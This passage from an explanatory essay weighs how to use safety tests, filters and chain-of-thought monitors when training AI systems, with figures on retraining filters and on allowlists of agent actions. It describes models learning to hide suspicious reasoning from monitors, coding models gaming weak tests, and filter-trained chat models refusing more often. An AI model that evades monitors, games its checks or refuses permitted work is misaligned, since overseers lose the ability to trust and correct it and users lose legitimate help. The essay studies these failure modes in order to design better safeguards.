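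Suppose the developers use the test only at the end, discarding any model that fails and starting again with another method. If 10 of 100 methods produce aligned models, 90 produce misaligned ones, and nine models from each group pass, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developers instead penalize failures during training, and a small change to the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass, the chance would be only about 10% by the post's estimate, because training would mostly make detectable misalignment undetectable.

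The post compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. One asks strangers to translate a sentence on the spot. The other announces the sentence in advance, so anyone can look up the translation.

The drawback of withholding the test is that only 18% of models pass, so the developers need between five and six training runs on average. The benefit also depends on how often the methods work and how much more likely aligned models are to pass. If only 1% of methods work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has just a 2% chance of being aligned. One commenter added that the methods probably aren't independent, so if alignment is hard, they may all fail, and repeated attempts won't help.

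Another commenter objected that training on the test might produce aligned models more often, which the comparison leaves out. Suppose it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but made the test worthless because every model passed. A model that passed would have a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% if the test were withheld, and the developers would need only one run. The choice therefore depends on whether the penalty teaches models the intended behavior faster than it teaches them to pass the test.

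The earlier experiments support both sides. Training on a guard's verdicts made the Qwen3Guard team's chat model safer, though mostly by making it refuse, while the coding models learned to exploit weak tests.

Developers have been most cautious about monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Penalizing suspicious reasoning can teach a model to leave it out and misbehave anyway. OpenAI considers directly grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning one of the clearest risks to this kind of monitoring. It also keeps flags from its misalignment monitors out of the reward. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring, from probes of a model's activations to human responders, and treats the risk of encouraging agents to evade them as a separate problem.

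Keeping a monitor's verdicts out of the reward may not keep the monitor useful indefinitely. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) measured how well models reason without a written chain of thought and how well they control what they write in one. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase that control. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

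Keeping the filter's verdicts out of training removes the training pressure toward both boundary-hugging and exploitation, but a search that uses the filter to select outputs still creates some pressure. Withholding the verdicts can also make the generator more dependent on the filter, because correction penalties reduce that dependence by putting the verdicts into the reward. A chat assistant trained this way refuses more often, because its generator keeps writing replies that the filter blocks.

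A developer can avoid part of this conflict by training on one filter's verdicts and checking the results with a held-out filter, as long as the two make different errors.

### Retraining the filter

Developers can also retrain the filter on the generator's latest outputs, so that it learns to recognize the errors the generator has found. Thind and colleagues tested one round of this on their three engineering systems. They gave two methods the same 2,100 extra points: 100 designs the optimizer had returned and 2,000 other points near the filter's boundary.

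One method retrained the network that estimates the size of the filter's errors, which sets the margin added at each point. The other fitted a correction directly to the filter's errors and added it to the filter score. The table gives the share of returned designs that were unsafe when all methods gave up the same amount of objective value.

| System | Original error network | Retrained error network | Fitted correction |
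|---|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 33% | 12% | 7% |
| Chemical plant | 34% | 23% | 8% |
| Water network | 44% | 43% | 10% |

The correction benefited much more from the same data than the retrained network did. This may be because the network learned only the size of each error, while the correction also accounted for whether the filter had been too lenient or too strict. When the allowed loss in objective value was only a quarter as large, retraining the network made almost no difference on any system, and the correction still left 42% of the reactor's designs unsafe.

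Even in the best case, 7% to 10% of designs were unsafe after the correction. A retrained filter has a new boundary, and the optimizer moves to the remaining errors along it. Beigi and colleagues found a similar limit in language models. Retraining the reward model on exploitative answers removed less than half of the increase in programs that gamed their tests.

Developers can retrain the filter repeatedly, but each round needs accurate labels for the new outputs. Labels from the old filter would reproduce its errors in the new one. If the filter has many separate gaps and each round closes only the one being exploited, retraining becomes the series of patches that Arbital warned about. Retraining reduces the exploitation that developers have already found, but it doesn't prevent boundary-hugging or dependence. It also makes the system less useful when the new filter blocks harmless outputs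 that resemble the exploits.

### Permitting listed actions

Arbital's remedy for endless patching is to list what a system may do instead of what it may not. For example, a coding agent might be allowed to read and edit files in one folder and run a fixed set of tests. The filter would block everything else, including actions that nobody thought of.

Suppose an agent could take 1,000 kinds of action, of which 50 are harmful. Its designers have examined 400 of them and found 20 to be harmful. If they forbid those 20, the other 30 harmful actions remain available, and the optimizer will use them if they improve the objective. If they instead permit only the 380 they found harmless, no harmful action is available, but the agent also loses 570 of the 950 harmless actions, or 60%.

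Permitted actions can still be harmful in combination. An agent that may read any file and send any email can leak a password without taking a forbidden action. Broad categories cause a similar problem, since an agent allowed to run any program can do whatever a program can do. Designers can narrow the categories, for example by letting the agent send email only to approved addresses, but each restriction also blocks some legitimate uses.

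For systems with few possible actions, such as a machine with a dozen commands, a list of permitted actions can remove most opportunities for exploitation. The list also has no score threshold for an agent to stay just below, so boundary-hugging in the usual sense can't occur, although the agent may still use a permitted action in ways the designers didn't intend. The agent may still depend on the list, because if it trained with only the listed actions, it never learned to avoid the others. If someone later adds a new tool, the agent's behavior with that tool is untested.

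The approach is hardest to apply to an assistant's replies, because nobody can list every acceptable one. A company could restrict an assistant to approved answers or a few narrow topics. That might suit a bank's customer service, but it would remove most of what people use a general assistant for. Allowing broader topics restores those uses but requires a classifier to check whether each reply is on a permitted topic, and optimization can exploit that classifier's errors too.
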